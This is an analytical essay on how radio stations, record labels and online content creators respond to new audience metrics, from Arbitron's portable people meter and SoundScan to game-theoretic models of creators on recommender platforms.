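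Ivie, who had no station to protect, gave the better evidence of a flaw. On an average day in January 2009, Arbitron could use data from only about 70 percent of Atlanta panelists aged 18 to 34, and the rate fell over the following months. In almost every market, the rate was even lower for young Black panelists. Arbitron could give more weight to panelists who carried their meters, but that would correct the ratings only if those who didn't had similar listening habits. Ivie asked what the people who left their meters behind listened to on the radio, and no one had a good answer.

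Skarzynski, Arbitron's chief executive, replied that the meter had also hurt other programs with loyal audiences. The conservative talk show host Sean Hannity had lost 60 percent in the move from diaries. This supports the view that much of the fall occurred because diaries had overstated listening, and a better sample would not reverse that part. But it does not rebut Ivie's evidence that the panel was failing to collect data from young Black listeners.

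The coalition's demands served both causes. Shagrin wanted Arbitron to use larger panels and to recruit panelists by home address and in person, as it had done in Houston. Those changes would make the ratings more accurate, regardless of which stations gained. She also wanted Arbitron to keep using the diaries until the PPM was accredited. An ally, David Honig, argued that stations should be free to leave their expensive contracts. Keeping the diaries would have preserved a system that favored stations with loyal audiences, whether or not it was accurate.

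Minority-owned companies had differing views of the PPM. Radio One, a large Black-owned broadcaster, had altered its programming, and its chief executive found the PPM useful. Shagrin said that Univision would not change its programming until the sample represented its listeners. She recalled telling an executive at an English-language network that a ratings change reflected a change in the population estimates. The executive didn't care whether the change was right and said, "I just want to program to the sample." That policy is rational for a station that needs to sell advertising next month, but if the sample is wrong, the listeners it misses lose programs they were using.

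### What an audit can do

Congress considered regulating ratings companies after hearings in 1963 and 1964, but decided the industry should regulate itself. Broadcasters set up the organization that became the Media Rating Council. Accounting firms audit each ratings service for the council, including how it recruits its sample, tests its meters and calculates its ratings. The audit reports can run to 400 pages, and the council keeps them confidential unless the service and the auditor agree to disclose them.

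The council's members then vote on accreditation. In 2009 it had about 115 members, including broadcasters, advertisers and advertising agencies, but no ratings companies. Broadcasters therefore help judge the companies that measure their audiences. Univision belonged to both the council and the coalition campaigning against the PPM. Members with a vested interest in a decision may not vote on it, and advertising buyers have good reason to resist inflated numbers. Still, nearly every broadcaster gains or loses when a rating changes, and outsiders can't read the audit to check whether the vote followed the evidence.

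The council cannot stop a company from selling unaccredited ratings. Its code of conduct says that a service should be audited before launch and preferably accredited too. Skarzynski was therefore correct that Arbitron broke no rule by launching the PPM in most of its markets without accreditation. In 2021 the council withdrew accreditation from Nielsen's national television ratings after the company undercounted viewers during the pandemic. Nielsen said in AdExchanger's *MRC Strips Nielsen Of Its National, Local TV Accreditation* that customers could still use the data. But the decision had some effect. AdExchanger's *Nielsen Wins Back Its Accreditation For National TV Ratings* reports that networks and agencies pledged to start trading on rival measurements before Nielsen regained its status.

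A measurement service can also leave the accreditation process, as VideoAmp and Nielsen One did (MediaPost, *VideoAmp, Nielsen One Pull Out Of MRC Accreditation Process*). In July 2026, Nielsen put the accreditation of its radio diaries on hold for six months while it changed their methods, according to MediaPost's *Nielsen Audio Updating Methods, Puts Diary Accreditation On Hiatus* (2026).

The PPM's latest losses followed years of warnings about its panels. In April 2022, *Media Ratings Council To Monitor Eight PPM Markets For Performance Declines* (Venta, 2022) reported that the council had found continuing declines in eight of the 30 accredited markets, including Baltimore and Houston. Univision had held up Houston's recruitment methods as a model in 2009, so the market's decline suggests that a good panel needs constant upkeep.

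In September 2026 the council revoked accreditation in Baltimore, Jacksonville, Philadelphia and Pittsburgh, and refused it to 18 unaccredited markets. These decisions cover 22 of the 48 PPM markets. The council published them on October 16, according to Spot and Web's *Radio USA, MRC revoca l’accreditamento Nielsen PPM in quattro mercati* (2026).

Stations in those cities still have to sell advertising with the PPM's figures or find buyers who will do without them. The consequences may also reach television. MediaPost's *MRC Revokes, Denies Nearly Two Dozen Nielsen PPM Markets* (2026) notes that the PPM is now integral to Nielsen's estimates of how many people watch national television together.

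## How long does adaptation take?

A network can retitle a newscast the same day a metric changes. Changing a radio station from Mexican pop to oldies means finding new announcers, advertisers and listeners, so an owner may take years to do it or start before the new metric takes effect.

### Changing formats before the meters arrived

In November 2009, at least seven months before Arbitron was due to switch from diaries to meters in Austin, Texas, Border Media dropped Hispanic formats from four of its stations there. The date is inferred from an Austin Chronicle article that reported the decision a month later and mentioned that month's House hearing on the PPM. One of the stations, KXXS, went from Mexican pop to syndicated oldies, a format that had soared in cities with the PPM. Another company, Emmis, dropped its hip-hop station and moved its rock station KGSR to that frequency, which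 had a stronger signal.

Sweeting (2007), in *Dynamic Product Repositioning in Differentiated Product Markets*, found that a station's audience share typically grows for about a year after a format change and then levels off. Switching early is therefore an advantage, because a station that changed in November would have gained part of its new audience by the time the first metered ratings came out.

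The role of the ratings in Border's decision is less clear. Jerry Del Core, who managed its Austin stations, said Spanish-language formats had lost half their estimated audience in some PPM markets and that this was "certainly one of our fears". The Emmis manager said the company had the meters "in the back of our minds". Neither described the PPM as the only reason.

There were other plausible reasons. The country was coming out of a deep recession. Competition for Spanish-speaking listeners in Austin had also grown. Sean Ross's *Stasis We Can't Believe In* (2008) notes that two Spanish-language hit stations had launched there within days of each other a year earlier. And Austin had gone years without an oldies station, so the format might have looked attractive under diaries too.

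In Sweeting's data, only 4.2 percent of commercial stations changed format in an average half-year between 1996 and 2006, so Border's four changes in one month suggest a common cause. That cause could as easily have been the recession as the PPM, though the meters probably influenced the timing and the choice of oldies. To tell whether Border would have kept its Spanish formats without the meters, we would need to know what it did in cities that still used the diary.

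### SoundScan: an overnight recount and a slower response

The difference between a recount and adaptation is clearer in the American music industry. Until May 25, 1991, the trade magazine Billboard ranked albums using reports from record store employees, whom labels often bribed with favors. It then switched to SoundScan, which counted sales from bar codes scanned at the checkout.

In the first week of SoundScan data, 34 albums that had dropped off the 200-place chart returned to it. McCourt and Rothenbuhler (1997), in *SoundScan and the consolidation of control in the popular music industry*, found that no more than four had done so in any of the previous 173 weeks. Other albums fell off the chart, including *Thicker Than Water* by the pop group the Triplets (Radio X, *How SoundScan Changed Music*, 2021). No label could have revived dozens of old albums in a week, so these changes came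 from the new way of counting sales rather than from labels adapting to it.

An album by the rap group N.W.A. entered the new chart at number 2. In the same week it entered the rhythm and blues chart, which still relied on store reports, at number 50. The two charts drew on different stores, so the difference in method may not explain the whole gap. The new count also had its own bias, because it covered chain stores better than independent ones. The number of college-oriented rock albums on the main chart fell from 18 to 11.

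The labels took longer to respond. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Accidental Chart Revolution* (1991), SoundScan had given all the major labels its weekly data free since January 1991, but none had agreed to pay for it by the time the new chart appeared. The president of MCA Records called the system flawed and the price outrageous. By June 1992, MCA and four of the other five major labels were subscribers. By about November 1991, twelve large concert promoters had bought regional sales figures, which they could use to plan tours.

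Changes in how labels released music are harder to date. McCourt and Rothenbuhler quote an Interscope Records promoter who said in 1994 that the label used to send a record to radio and stores at the same time, but now built awareness through touring, radio and MTV before releasing the album. This approach concentrates sales in the first week, which helps an album enter the chart near the top. Before SoundScan, two new albums entered the top 40 together in only 6 of 173 weeks, whereas three or more did so in 65 of 185 weeks afterwards.

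Some of that increase must have come from the change in how sales were counted, since store employees' reports had made albums climb gradually even when fans bought them at once. The change in counting should produce a jump in May 1991, while a change in release strategy should produce a further rise over the following years. McCourt and Rothenbuhler give averages for the whole period, which don't show how much each change contributed.

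Anand and Peterson's *When Market Information Constitutes Fields* (2000) suggests why labels might respond slowly. They use the Billboard charts to argue that a change in how an industry measures its market can abruptly change how participants understand the industry. A label that had thought the market for country or rap was small had to revise that belief before it could decide to sign more country singers or rappers. NBC moved faster. According to Surf Wiki, its series *Hot Country Nights*, an attempt to profit from country music's growing popularity, began in November 1991, but the network cancelled it after one season. Country music may have been growing anyway, so SoundScan may not have been the reason for the series.

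A later change to the charts produced better evidence of adaptation. *Billboard Introduces New Chart Methodology* (Freeman, 2012) reported that the main country songs chart counted only radio play until October 2012, when Billboard added downloads and streams. The R&B/hip-hop and Latin songs charts changed at the same time. Saving Country Music's *How Billboard's New Consumption Chart Could Have A Big Impact* points out that the new rule also gave country songs credit for play on pop stations. Songs with pop appeal would therefore have risen even if nobody had recorded anything new.

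Shi's dissertation, *Essays on the Consequences of Market Democratization for Organizations*, avoids this problem by measuring crossover appeal from the sound of the recordings, which does not depend on how Billboard counts. Producers became more likely to release songs that crossed genres, though the effect was weaker among specialists and those with moderate experience. In the journal version, *A Change of Tune* (2022), Shi attributes the shift to genre-specific radio stations losing some of their power to decide what became a hit. The credit for pop airplay could also have encouraged producers to release songs that crossed genres.

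### A range of delays

The table arranges these cases and some of the broadcasting responses by how long they took.

| Change in metric | Response | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| PPM in Austin, due summer 2010 | Border Media drops Hispanic formats at four stations | At least 7 months before |
| People meter, September 1987 | NBC withdraws from advance advertising deals | 4 months before |
| SoundScan chart, May 1991 | 34 albums return to the chart (recount) | Same week |
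| SoundScan chart, May 1991 | Concert promoters buy the sales data | About 6 months after |
| Three-minute rule, January 2025 | Few sports stations have changed their schedules | 12 months after |
| SoundScan chart, May 1991 | Five of six major labels subscribe | Within 13 months |
| SoundScan chart, May 1991 | A label builds awareness before releasing albums | By 1994, about 3 years after |
| PPM, first used for ratings in 2007 | Stations move commercial breaks to the quarter-hour | By July 2010, about 3 years after |
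| PPM, first used for ratings in 2007 | Stations buy processors to strengthen their codes | 2015, about 8 years after |

Most of these dates show when someone recorded a response, which may have begun earlier. The measured delay also depends on the starting point. Stations moved their commercial breaks three years after the first metered ratings but only about seven months after Arbitron advised them to. They could not buy a Voltair until Telos began selling it. Even so, an experiment lasting a few weeks on an online platform would miss most responses this slow.

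### Why some responses take years

Cost is one reason adaptation takes time. Sweeting estimated that a format change reduces a radio station's revenue by about 12 percent in the following quarters, even after accounting for audience size. Further costs, such as new staff and marketing, ranged from a similar amount to a full year's revenue. Sweeting (2013), in *Dynamic Product Positioning in Differentiated Product Markets*, put the total cost at 30 to 60 percent of a year's revenue. In markets of more than a million people, the preferred estimate was $2.5 million for stations that earned an average of $4.8 million a year.

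One station in Raleigh and Durham, North Carolina, spent nine months planning its 2007 change from country music to sports. It replaced all of its announcers and advertising sales staff, and played rock for a couple of months to drive away country fans who might have complained about the sports programs. The owners expected the change to take at least two years to pay for itself.

Adaptation also takes longer when feedback is noisy or infrequent. Suppose a new schedule really raises a station's rating by 10 percent, and the standard error of each published rating is also 10 percent. For the gain to be twice its own standard error, a manager needs eight ratings from before the change and eight from after it. The wait after the change is eight months with monthly ratings, and four years in small markets, which Arbitron rated only in spring and fall. It is longer still if the same panelists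 stay from one rating to the next, because their quirks don't average out. An announcer's banter is easier to adjust, since a manager can look at the minute-by-minute audience for many breaks in one week.

Contracts delay the financial effect of a new rating. In *Effects of Mergers in Two-sided Markets*, Jeziorski (2012) notes that stations and advertisers negotiate prices in advance using forecast ratings, and that many stations compensate advertisers if the audience falls short. A station whose rating drops may therefore not bear the full loss until the next negotiation. Staff contracts also discourage format changes. Ross lists buying them out among the costs, and observes that owners are reluctant to give up even a weak station's revenue for several months. These costs help to explain why so few stations changed format in the fall of 2008.

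Owners also copy each other. Ross describes a chain reaction in which companies across the country rush to copy a successful new format, even on stations that had no particular need to change. Imitation can thus delay a response and then make it sudden. A change of ownership can have a similar effect. Jeziorski reports that about 14 percent of stations changed format in a year at the height of the radio merger wave that began in 1996. The average in Sweeting's data is about 8 percent a year.

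Finally, producers may not know what a new rule rewards or how long it will last. A trial period helps them learn what it rewards. Austin stations, for example, were to begin encoding their signals in January 2010 and see test results before the official ratings began. Producers have no comparable way to learn how long the rule will last, and a programmer who expects another change in two years has little reason to spend a year's revenue on a format that suits the current one.

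### How fast would stations leave music?

Sweeting also simulated how quickly stations would respond to a new incentive. In 2009 Congress considered making music stations pay performers and record labels a share of advertising revenue, while exempting talk stations. Like a new metric, this fee would change which formats are most profitable.

The simulation covered 713 music stations in 51 markets, and each company considered what its rivals might do when choosing its formats. Compared with having no fee, a 10 percent fee reduced the number of music stations by 4.6 percent after two and a half years and by 9.4 percent after 20 years. The change was modest because the listeners advertisers pay most for, people aged 25 to 49, tend to like music, and because each station that left music made the remaining ones more profitable.

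Raising the cost of a format change by 25 percent slowed the response but had little effect on the long-run outcome. The drop was 3.3 percent instead of 4.6 after two and a half years, and 9.0 percent instead of 9.4 after 20 years. When changing formats is expensive, an owner has more reason to wait and see whether a competitor does it first.

Congress did not pass the bill, so nobody can check the forecast. The National Association of Broadcasters, which opposed the fee, helped fund the research, but Sweeting's prediction was milder than the association's warning that the number of music stations would "dramatically decrease". The simulation assumes the fee comes as a surprise, which rules out early moves like Border's.

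### A model of gradual adjustment

The simplest model of a gradual response is partial adjustment:

x(t+1) = x(t) + λ(x* − x(t))

Here x is what producers do now, such as the percentage of stations that play music, and x* is what they would do after adapting fully to the new metric. Each period they close a fraction λ of the remaining gap. After t periods, the part of the original gap that remains is (1 − λ)ᵗ, so the time needed to close half of it is

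half-life = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(1 − λ)

If λ is 0.2 a month, half the gap closes in about 3.1 months and 90 percent in about 10.3.

Sweeting's simulation allows a rough test of partial adjustment. Its stations made 49 percent of the long-run change in the first two and a half years, which corresponds to a λ of 12.6 percent per half-year, or about 2.2 percent a month. The table compares the predictions of partial adjustment at that rate with the rest of the simulation.

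| Time after a 10% fee | Fall in music stations | Share of the 20-year change | Partial adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8% | 19% | 13% |
| 2½ years | 4.6% | 49% | 49% (fitted) |
| 5 years | 7.3% | 77% | 74% |
| 10 years | 9.1% | 96% | 93% |

The fit is good for such a simple formula, but it gets worse when the fee changes. Partial adjustment assumes that producers close the same fraction of a large gap as of a small one. With a 20 percent fee, stations made 63 percent of the long-run change in two and a half years, not 49 percent. Each station either plays music or doesn't, and a larger fee makes changing worthwhile for more of them. The curve is smooth because it averages many stations that each make one abrupt change.

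Another problem is that producers in the model don't respond until x* changes, whereas Border acted months before the meters arrived. The formula could allow for this if x* changed when Arbitron announced the PPM for Austin, but the result would then depend on a guess about when owners started to believe the announcement.

The model also predicts that if a measurer restored the old metric, producers would return to their old behavior as fast as they had left it. That is unlikely when producers have closed down or have dismissed people with rare skills. Ross observed that after 15 years of the PPM, few people in radio still knew how to make the older kind of show, which suggests a much smaller λ for the return.

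Despite these faults, the model is useful for comparing how quickly producers respond with the time between rule changes. Nielsen's one-minute rule is due 27 months after its three-minute rule. By then, producers with a λ of 0.2 a month would have closed more than 99 percent of the gap. At the rate fitted to Sweeting's format changes, they would have closed about 45 percent when the target changed again.

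### Who moves faster, the measurer or the producer?

If producers adapt quickly and the metric rarely changes, they can treat it as fixed and find the best response to it. If the measurer updates the metric faster than producers can change, producers have to consider how the measurer will react to them. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) shows mathematically that if the difference in speed is large enough, the slower side becomes the leader, meaning the side that has to anticipate the other's reaction. Strategic classification is the study of scoring rules when the people being scored can change their behavior to get a better score. Earlier work in this field assumed that the measurer leads by choosing a rule and everyone else follows.

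They illustrate this with spam. If an email filter stays the same for months, spammers write whatever gets past it. If the filter retrains every few hours and spammers change their messages once a week, getting past today's filter is of little use. They do better to choose messages that will still get through after the filter has retrained on them. Some ride-share drivers have exploited a fast algorithm in this way. They logged off together, waited for the pricing system to detect a shortage and raise fares, and then logged back on.

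Producers and the measurer can both be better off when producers lead. In one example, the measurer uses regression to predict an outcome from a feature that has a proper weight of 1 and that producers can inflate by up to 2 units.

| | Measurer leads | Producers lead |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of inflation | 2 | 1 |
| Weight given to the feature | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Producers' gain in score | 0.4 | 0.5 |
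| Measurer's avoidable error | 0.40 | 0.25 |

When the measurer leads, producers inflate the feature as much as they can, so the measurer gives it almost no weight. Producers inflate less when they lead, because the more they inflate the feature, the less weight the refitted rule will give it.

This example leaves out the constant term that a regression normally includes. With one, the measurer could subtract any inflation common to all producers, who would then gain nothing whichever side led. A second example avoids this weakness because only producers with a negative true label can inflate their features. Both sides again do at least as well when producers lead as when the measurer does, and in some simulations both do better.

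A more serious limitation is that Zrnic and colleagues treat the producers as a group with a common goal. In the regression example, a single producer who inflated by 2 while the others kept to 1 would gain 1.0, twice as much as the others. The drivers managed to act together, but competing radio stations would find that harder, as their rush to buy the Voltair suggests.

Stations can adjust their commercial breaks in months, while Nielsen's rules last for years, so Nielsen leads in that case. For format changes, neither side is much faster, so the result doesn't show which one leads.

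Producers also differ in speed among themselves. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, studied a measurer that keeps refitting its rule to data from people who are still reacting to earlier rules. One of their examples has the same form as partial adjustment:

d(t) = (1 − δ)d(t−1) + δD(θ)

Here d is the mix of behavior in the data, θ is the current rule, D(θ) is how people would behave if they fully responded to θ, and δ plays the role of λ. The form is an assumption. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) analyzes a more general case in which the data can depend in any way on the whole history of rules.

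In another of Brown and colleagues' examples, behavior depends on past behavior as well as on the rule, so the response to a change builds up over several rounds. Suppose a one-unit change in the rule moves behavior by 0.6 units in the first round, and 60 percent of any movement carries over to the next. If the rule then stays in place, behavior eventually moves by 0.6 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 1.5 units, so a measurer who checked only the first round would see less than half of the effect. If the measurer refitted the rule every round, each adjustment would be 1.2 times as large as the previous one, and the process would never settle. It would settle if both figures were 0.4, because each adjustment would then be only 0.8 times as large as the previous one.

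One remedy is to wait until behavior has stopped changing before refitting the rule. This fits how Brown and colleagues define the best rule. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that their best rule is the one with the lowest long-term loss if the measurer keeps using it. Brown and colleagues compared waiting with refitting every round in a simulation of loan applications based on credit records for 18,357 people. One group of applicants responded to the current rule, a second to the previous rule and a third to the one before that. Waiting for all three groups to catch up often required fewer refits, but refitting every round reached a stable rule sooner in every setting they tried.

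Over the first ten rounds, the fastest group received 2.37 percent more favorable predictions than the slowest when the measurer refitted every round, and 2.09 percent more when it waited. The groups started with identical credit records, so the gap came entirely from how soon they responded to each new rule.

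## What do models of competing creators predict?

Economists and computer scientists have built mathematical models of how creators, the producers on online platforms, respond to a metric. In the simplest model, one video maker has no rivals. The creator chooses an amount of quality, q, and an amount of bait, b, such as a misleading title. The platform pays according to the score q + ab, where a is the weight that bait carries in the metric. After costs, the creator earns

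q + ab − q²/2 − kb²/2

The creator adds quality (q) and bait (b) until more of either would lower the creator's net payoff, which gives q = 1 and b = a/k. With k = 0.5, cutting a from 1 to 0.2 lowers bait from 2 to 0.4 and leaves quality unchanged.

Quality stays the same only because the two costs are separate. In practice, time spent on the title leaves less time for editing. Adding 0.2qb to the costs makes each activity harder the more the creator does of the other. Cutting a, the weight on bait, from 1 to 0.2 then raises quality from about 0.65 to 1 and lowers bait from about 1.74 to 0.

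The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed this problem in 1991 for employees with several tasks. If the tasks compete for the same effort and the employer can measure only some of them, higher pay for the measured tasks leads employees to put less effort into the others. The employer may do better with weaker incentives, or even a fixed salary. The numbers above also fit this case if the platform pays only for bait and the creator's reward for quality is pride in the work. Raising the payment for bait from 0.2 to 1 then lowers quality from 1 to 0.65.

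### Competing for a fixed amount of attention

A creator with rivals needs a higher score than theirs, so the best choice depends on what they make. Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, call this competition an exposure game. Each viewer and each piece of content has a vector, a list of numbers that recommendation systems use to describe tastes and subject matter. The system predicts a rating by multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding the results, written c·s for viewer c and content s. Creator i's share of that viewer's attention is

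exp(c·sᵢ ÷ τ) ÷ the sum of exp(c·sⱼ ÷ τ) over all creators j

The temperature, τ, controls how widely the platform spreads exposure. If two items have predicted ratings of 0.8 and 0.6, the higher-rated one gets all the exposure when τ is 0, 88 percent when τ is 0.1, and 55 percent when τ is 1. Platforms raise the temperature when they explore, showing lower-ranked items to learn how viewers react. All content vectors have the same length, so creators can choose the subject of their content but not its quality.

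A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices that no creator can improve on by changing alone. Hron and colleagues proved that every exposure game has at least one equilibrium if creators can randomize, or equivalently divide their output among several kinds of content. If each creator must choose one kind, there may be no equilibrium, even with two creators and vectors of two numbers. Creators could then keep reacting to one another indefinitely. Technical choices that seem unrelated to creators also matter. With two creators, two-number vectors and a temperature of zero, an equilibrium in which neither creator randomizes always exists if the vectors contain no negative numbers, but may not exist if they do.

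Raising the temperature can reduce variety. Suppose 60 percent of viewers want only politics, 40 percent want only cooking, and there are three creators. At a temperature of zero, one equilibrium has two creators covering politics, with 30 percent of the audience each, and the third covering cooking, with 40 percent. A politics creator who switched to cooking would share that audience and get only 20 percent. At a temperature of 1, one equilibrium has all three making the same blend of mostly politics and some cooking. The predicted rating drops from 1 to 0.83 for politics viewers and to 0.55 for cooking viewers.

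Exploration can discourage niche content, even though it might seem to help niche creators by giving them exposure they would not otherwise get. At a high temperature, when the recommender explores more, every small gain in predicted rating brings a little more exposure from every viewer, so creators do best by appealing to the average viewer. At a low temperature, a creator ranked second for a viewer gets almost no exposure, so it is better to be some group's first choice.

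Hron and colleagues tested this with recommendation systems trained on film ratings from 943 people and music data from 13,698. They let 10 or 100 simulated creators adjust their content in small steps to gain exposure. At a temperature of 1, the creators converged on the same content in both datasets. Longer vectors, which describe tastes in more detail, made the creators aim more of their content at men, who made up 71 percent of the film audience.

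The researchers propose using such simulations to check a ranking change before launch, because an ordinary experiment cannot easily measure how creators will respond. A platform can show the new ranking to half of its viewers, but most creators have viewers in both halves. Creators may also take longer to adapt than the experiment lasts, as radio stations often did.

### When do creators specialize?

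Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt (2022), in *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems*, let creators choose quality as well as subject. The direction of the content vector represents genre, and its length represents quality. The platform shows each viewer the item with the highest predicted rating. A creator's profit is

number of viewers won − qualityᵝ

The exponent β is at least 1. The larger it is, the faster costs rise with quality.

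Creators in this model randomize what they make, because a rival could beat any fixed choice with a slightly better item and take all the viewers. With one viewer and P creators, the probability that a creator's quality is at most p is p raised to the power β ÷ (P − 1). If β is 2, going from two creators to five lowers a creator's average quality from 0.67 to 0.33, because each has a smaller chance of recovering the cost. The average quality of the best item also falls, from 0.80 to 0.71. Competition reduces expected profit to zero in both cases.

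Whether creators specialize depends on how expensive it is to please different viewers with the same work. Suppose two viewers have completely unrelated tastes. A work that gives each of them a value of 1 needs a vector of length √2, so it costs (√2)ᵝ, while two separate works cost 1 each. The combined work costs 2 when β is 2, the same as the separate works, but 4 when β is 4. For two equally large groups, creators start to specialize when β exceeds

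β* = 2 ÷ (1 − cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the two groups' taste vectors. The threshold is 2 for unrelated tastes (90 degrees) and 4 for an angle of 60 degrees. If the tastes are identical, creators never specialize. The number of creators doesn't affect the threshold.

The general condition covers any set of viewers. Take every work of quality 1, list the values it gives to the N viewers, and raise each value to the power β to get y₁, …, y_N. An equilibrium with a single genre exists exactly when

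largest y₁ × … × y_N from one work = largest y₁ × … × y_N from averaging the lists of several works

In a symmetric equilibrium, all creators randomize in the same way. If averaging gives a larger product, every such equilibrium has more than one genre.

Specialization also lets creators make a profit, because creators in different genres compete less directly. With two creators and two viewers with unrelated tastes, each creator wins one viewer on average and spends 2/β, so the expected profit is 1 − 2/β. That is zero when β is 2 and half the value of one viewer when β is 4.

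Jagadeesan and colleagues estimated the threshold from 100,000 film ratings. It generally fell as the vectors got longer, so a platform that describes tastes in more detail may encourage specialization. But the ratings contain no information about the cost of making films, so the researchers had to assume a cost function. Their estimates therefore can't show whether real filmmakers are above the threshold.

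### Why clickbait and quality can rise together

The opening example left out the possibility that viewers will refuse content with too much bait. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, include it. In their main example, content has an engagement score of q + b and costs q + γb to make, where γ is less than 1 because bait is cheaper than quality. A viewer's benefit is

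v + q − b/t

where v is the value of content with no effort put into it, and t is the viewer's tolerance for bait. The platform shows the highest-scoring item that the viewer would accept, meaning one with a benefit of at least zero. Its creator earns 1.

Creators start with bait because it raises the score with less effort than quality does. Once any more bait would make the viewer refuse the item, creators can add bait only if they also add quality. If v and t are both 1, an item with bait of 3 needs quality of at least 2. The items with the highest scores therefore have the most quality and the most bait.

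The table shows this example for two creators, with v and t equal to 1. The averages are for the item the viewer sees.

| How the platform chooses | Quality | Bait | Viewer's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement, bait costs nothing | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
| By engagement, bait costs half as much as quality | 0.14 | 1.06 | 0.08 |
| By quality alone | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 |
| At random among acceptable items | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

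Making bait harder to produce lowers quality by almost 80 percent here, whereas it would have no effect on quality in the opening example. Creators here are competing for a fixed prize, so any effort they put into bait is effort they can't put into quality. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that a platform could improve quality by publishing its ranking formula, since creators would no longer have to work out how to game it. But in this example viewers would be slightly worse off because the additional bait outweighs the benefit of the better quality, so average quality is a poor measure of what viewers gain.

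Viewers do better with random recommendations than with engagement ranking here because random selection gives creators no reason to add bait. The researchers prove that random recommendations are always better for viewers when viewers are alike and v is positive. When viewers differ in their tolerance for bait, either system can be better for them.

Ranking by engagement can even produce less engagement than ranking by quality. If viewers' tolerance varies widely, each creator has to aim at a small group and can't recover the cost of producing high-quality content. Ranking by quality doesn't split the audience this way, because every viewer prefers the same item. However, a platform can't observe quality directly and would have to estimate it, for example from viewer surveys.

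Immorlica and colleagues tested the predicted link between bait and quality using a survey in which 1,730 Twitter users rated the tweets at the top of their feeds. They measured bait by the tweet author's apparent anger and quality by the number of likes. The correlation between the two was 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one.

This is weak support, because likes are a form of engagement and angry tweets may attract them without being any better. In the engagement-ranked feed, the correlation was also lower within political tweets (0.09) and within other tweets (0.05) than across both groups combined, so some of the overall correlation may come from political tweets being both angrier and more popular.

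### Rewards that crowd creators together

Paying more for better content can still leave many viewers with nothing they want. In *Rethinking Incentives in Recommender Systems*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2023) studied payment rules that are both merit-based and monotone. A rule is merit-based if a creator whose content matches a viewer better earns at least as much as one whose content matches less well. It is monotone if the total paid to creators for a viewer never falls when one creator's content becomes a better match. Paying for exposure and paying for engagement both meet these conditions.

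Suppose ten creators are paid according to their exposure to 20 viewers. Eleven viewers want the same popular topic, and each of the other nine wants a different one. If all ten creators cover the popular topic, they average 1.1 viewers each. A creator who switched to a niche topic would get only one, so they all stay. Eleven viewers find what they want, whereas all 20 would if each creator covered a different topic.

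Yao and colleagues proved that every merit-based, monotone rule leads to this crowding in games of this form. When there are many creators and viewers pay attention to the top K items, total welfare is at most about K/(K + 1) of the best possible. This limit is one half if viewers look only at the first item and five sixths if they look at five.

Their remedy is to pay creators for their lead over those ranked below them. Let σ₁ be the best match score for a viewer, σ₂ the next best, and so on down to σₙ, with σₙ₊₁ = 0. In the simplest version, the creator in position i receives

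fᵢ(σᵢ − σᵢ₊₁) + fᵢ₊₁(σᵢ₊₁ − σᵢ₊₂) + … + fₙ(σₙ − σₙ₊₁)

The weights f never increase down the list. If only f₁ is above zero, the top creator earns f₁ times their lead over second place, and two equally good creators on the same topic both earn nothing. This would give the ten creators in the example a reason to spread out. If the platform sets each weight equal to the attention viewers give that position, a creator gains from a change exactly as much as total welfare does. Creators acting in their own interest can then only raise welfare, but they may stop before reaching the best arrangement.

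In Yao and colleagues' simulations, this rule produced more welfare than payments for exposure or engagement, mainly by serving smaller groups better. Its advantage shrank when creators had to pay to move away from their usual content. This limitation is important if taking up a new subject requires as large an investment as a new radio format. A creator who made that investment could also lose most of the income from it as soon as an equally good rival arrived.

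### Better matching and less content

Platforms also depend on creators to keep producing. Yao, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms*, fix each creator's subject and quality and let them choose only how much to make. For a single viewer, creator i's payoff from making xᵢ items is

xᵢ exp(mwᵢ) ÷ the sum of xⱼ exp(mwⱼ) over all creators j − cost of xᵢ

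Here wᵢ is how well the creator's work suits the viewer, and m is how strictly the platform favors good matches.

Suppose two creators have match scores of 1 and 0.5, and each item costs 1 to make. When m is 0, the platform ignores the match scores. Total output is then 0.50 items (the model allows fractions), and the viewer's average match is 0.75. When m is 4, the average match rises to 0.94 but total output falls to 0.21. The better-matched creator now gets most of the exposure whatever the other one does, so neither gains much by making more.

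Yao and colleagues proved that, for a single viewer, stricter matching always raises satisfaction but lowers total output beyond some point. They found the same trade-off in simulations with 1,000 viewers and 200 creators. Adjusting the strictness for each viewer raised a combined measure of satisfaction and output by more than 20 percent compared with nearly exact matching. The best settings were least strict for viewers who liked a wide range of creators.

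The size of that gain depends on the combined measure, which counts each unit of output as a benefit. When the platform ignores match scores, creators compete only on volume, and much of what they make may be of little use to anyone. The result also complicates the advice on exploration, because exploration leads to more content in this model but makes content more alike in Hron and colleagues' model. Neither model lets creators choose both subject and volume, so together they don't show whether more exploration would produce a larger variety of content or just more of the same.

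### Do real creators behave like this?

Most of these models assume that creators know the ranking rule and the audience's tastes. Hron and colleagues argue that this is a reasonable approximation for popular YouTube creators, who have detailed statistics and strong financial reasons to experiment. They consider it less realistic to assume that creators can control exactly how the system represents their content as a vector. Sports radio's slow reaction to the three-minute rule suggests that even publishing a rule doesn't guarantee a prompt response.

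Yao, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators*, dropped the assumption that creators know how to find their best response. Their simulated creators try a small change at random and keep it if it increases their reward. In one example, five creators compete for five viewers, with one viewer at the center of a map and the other four around it. The only equilibrium gives each viewer a creator, which is the best outcome for viewers. But the creators all started in the same area and didn't reach that equilibrium. Two ended up competing for the central viewer, two served one outer viewer each, and the fifth settled on neither of the remaining viewers because no small step toward them appeared to increase its reward.

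The researchers propose giving poorly served viewers more weight when recommending content or paying creators. In a three-week test on a large short-video platform, this increased engagement and the diversity of content. Three weeks gave creators little time to adapt, so the gain may have come largely from recommending existing videos differently rather than from creators changing what they made.

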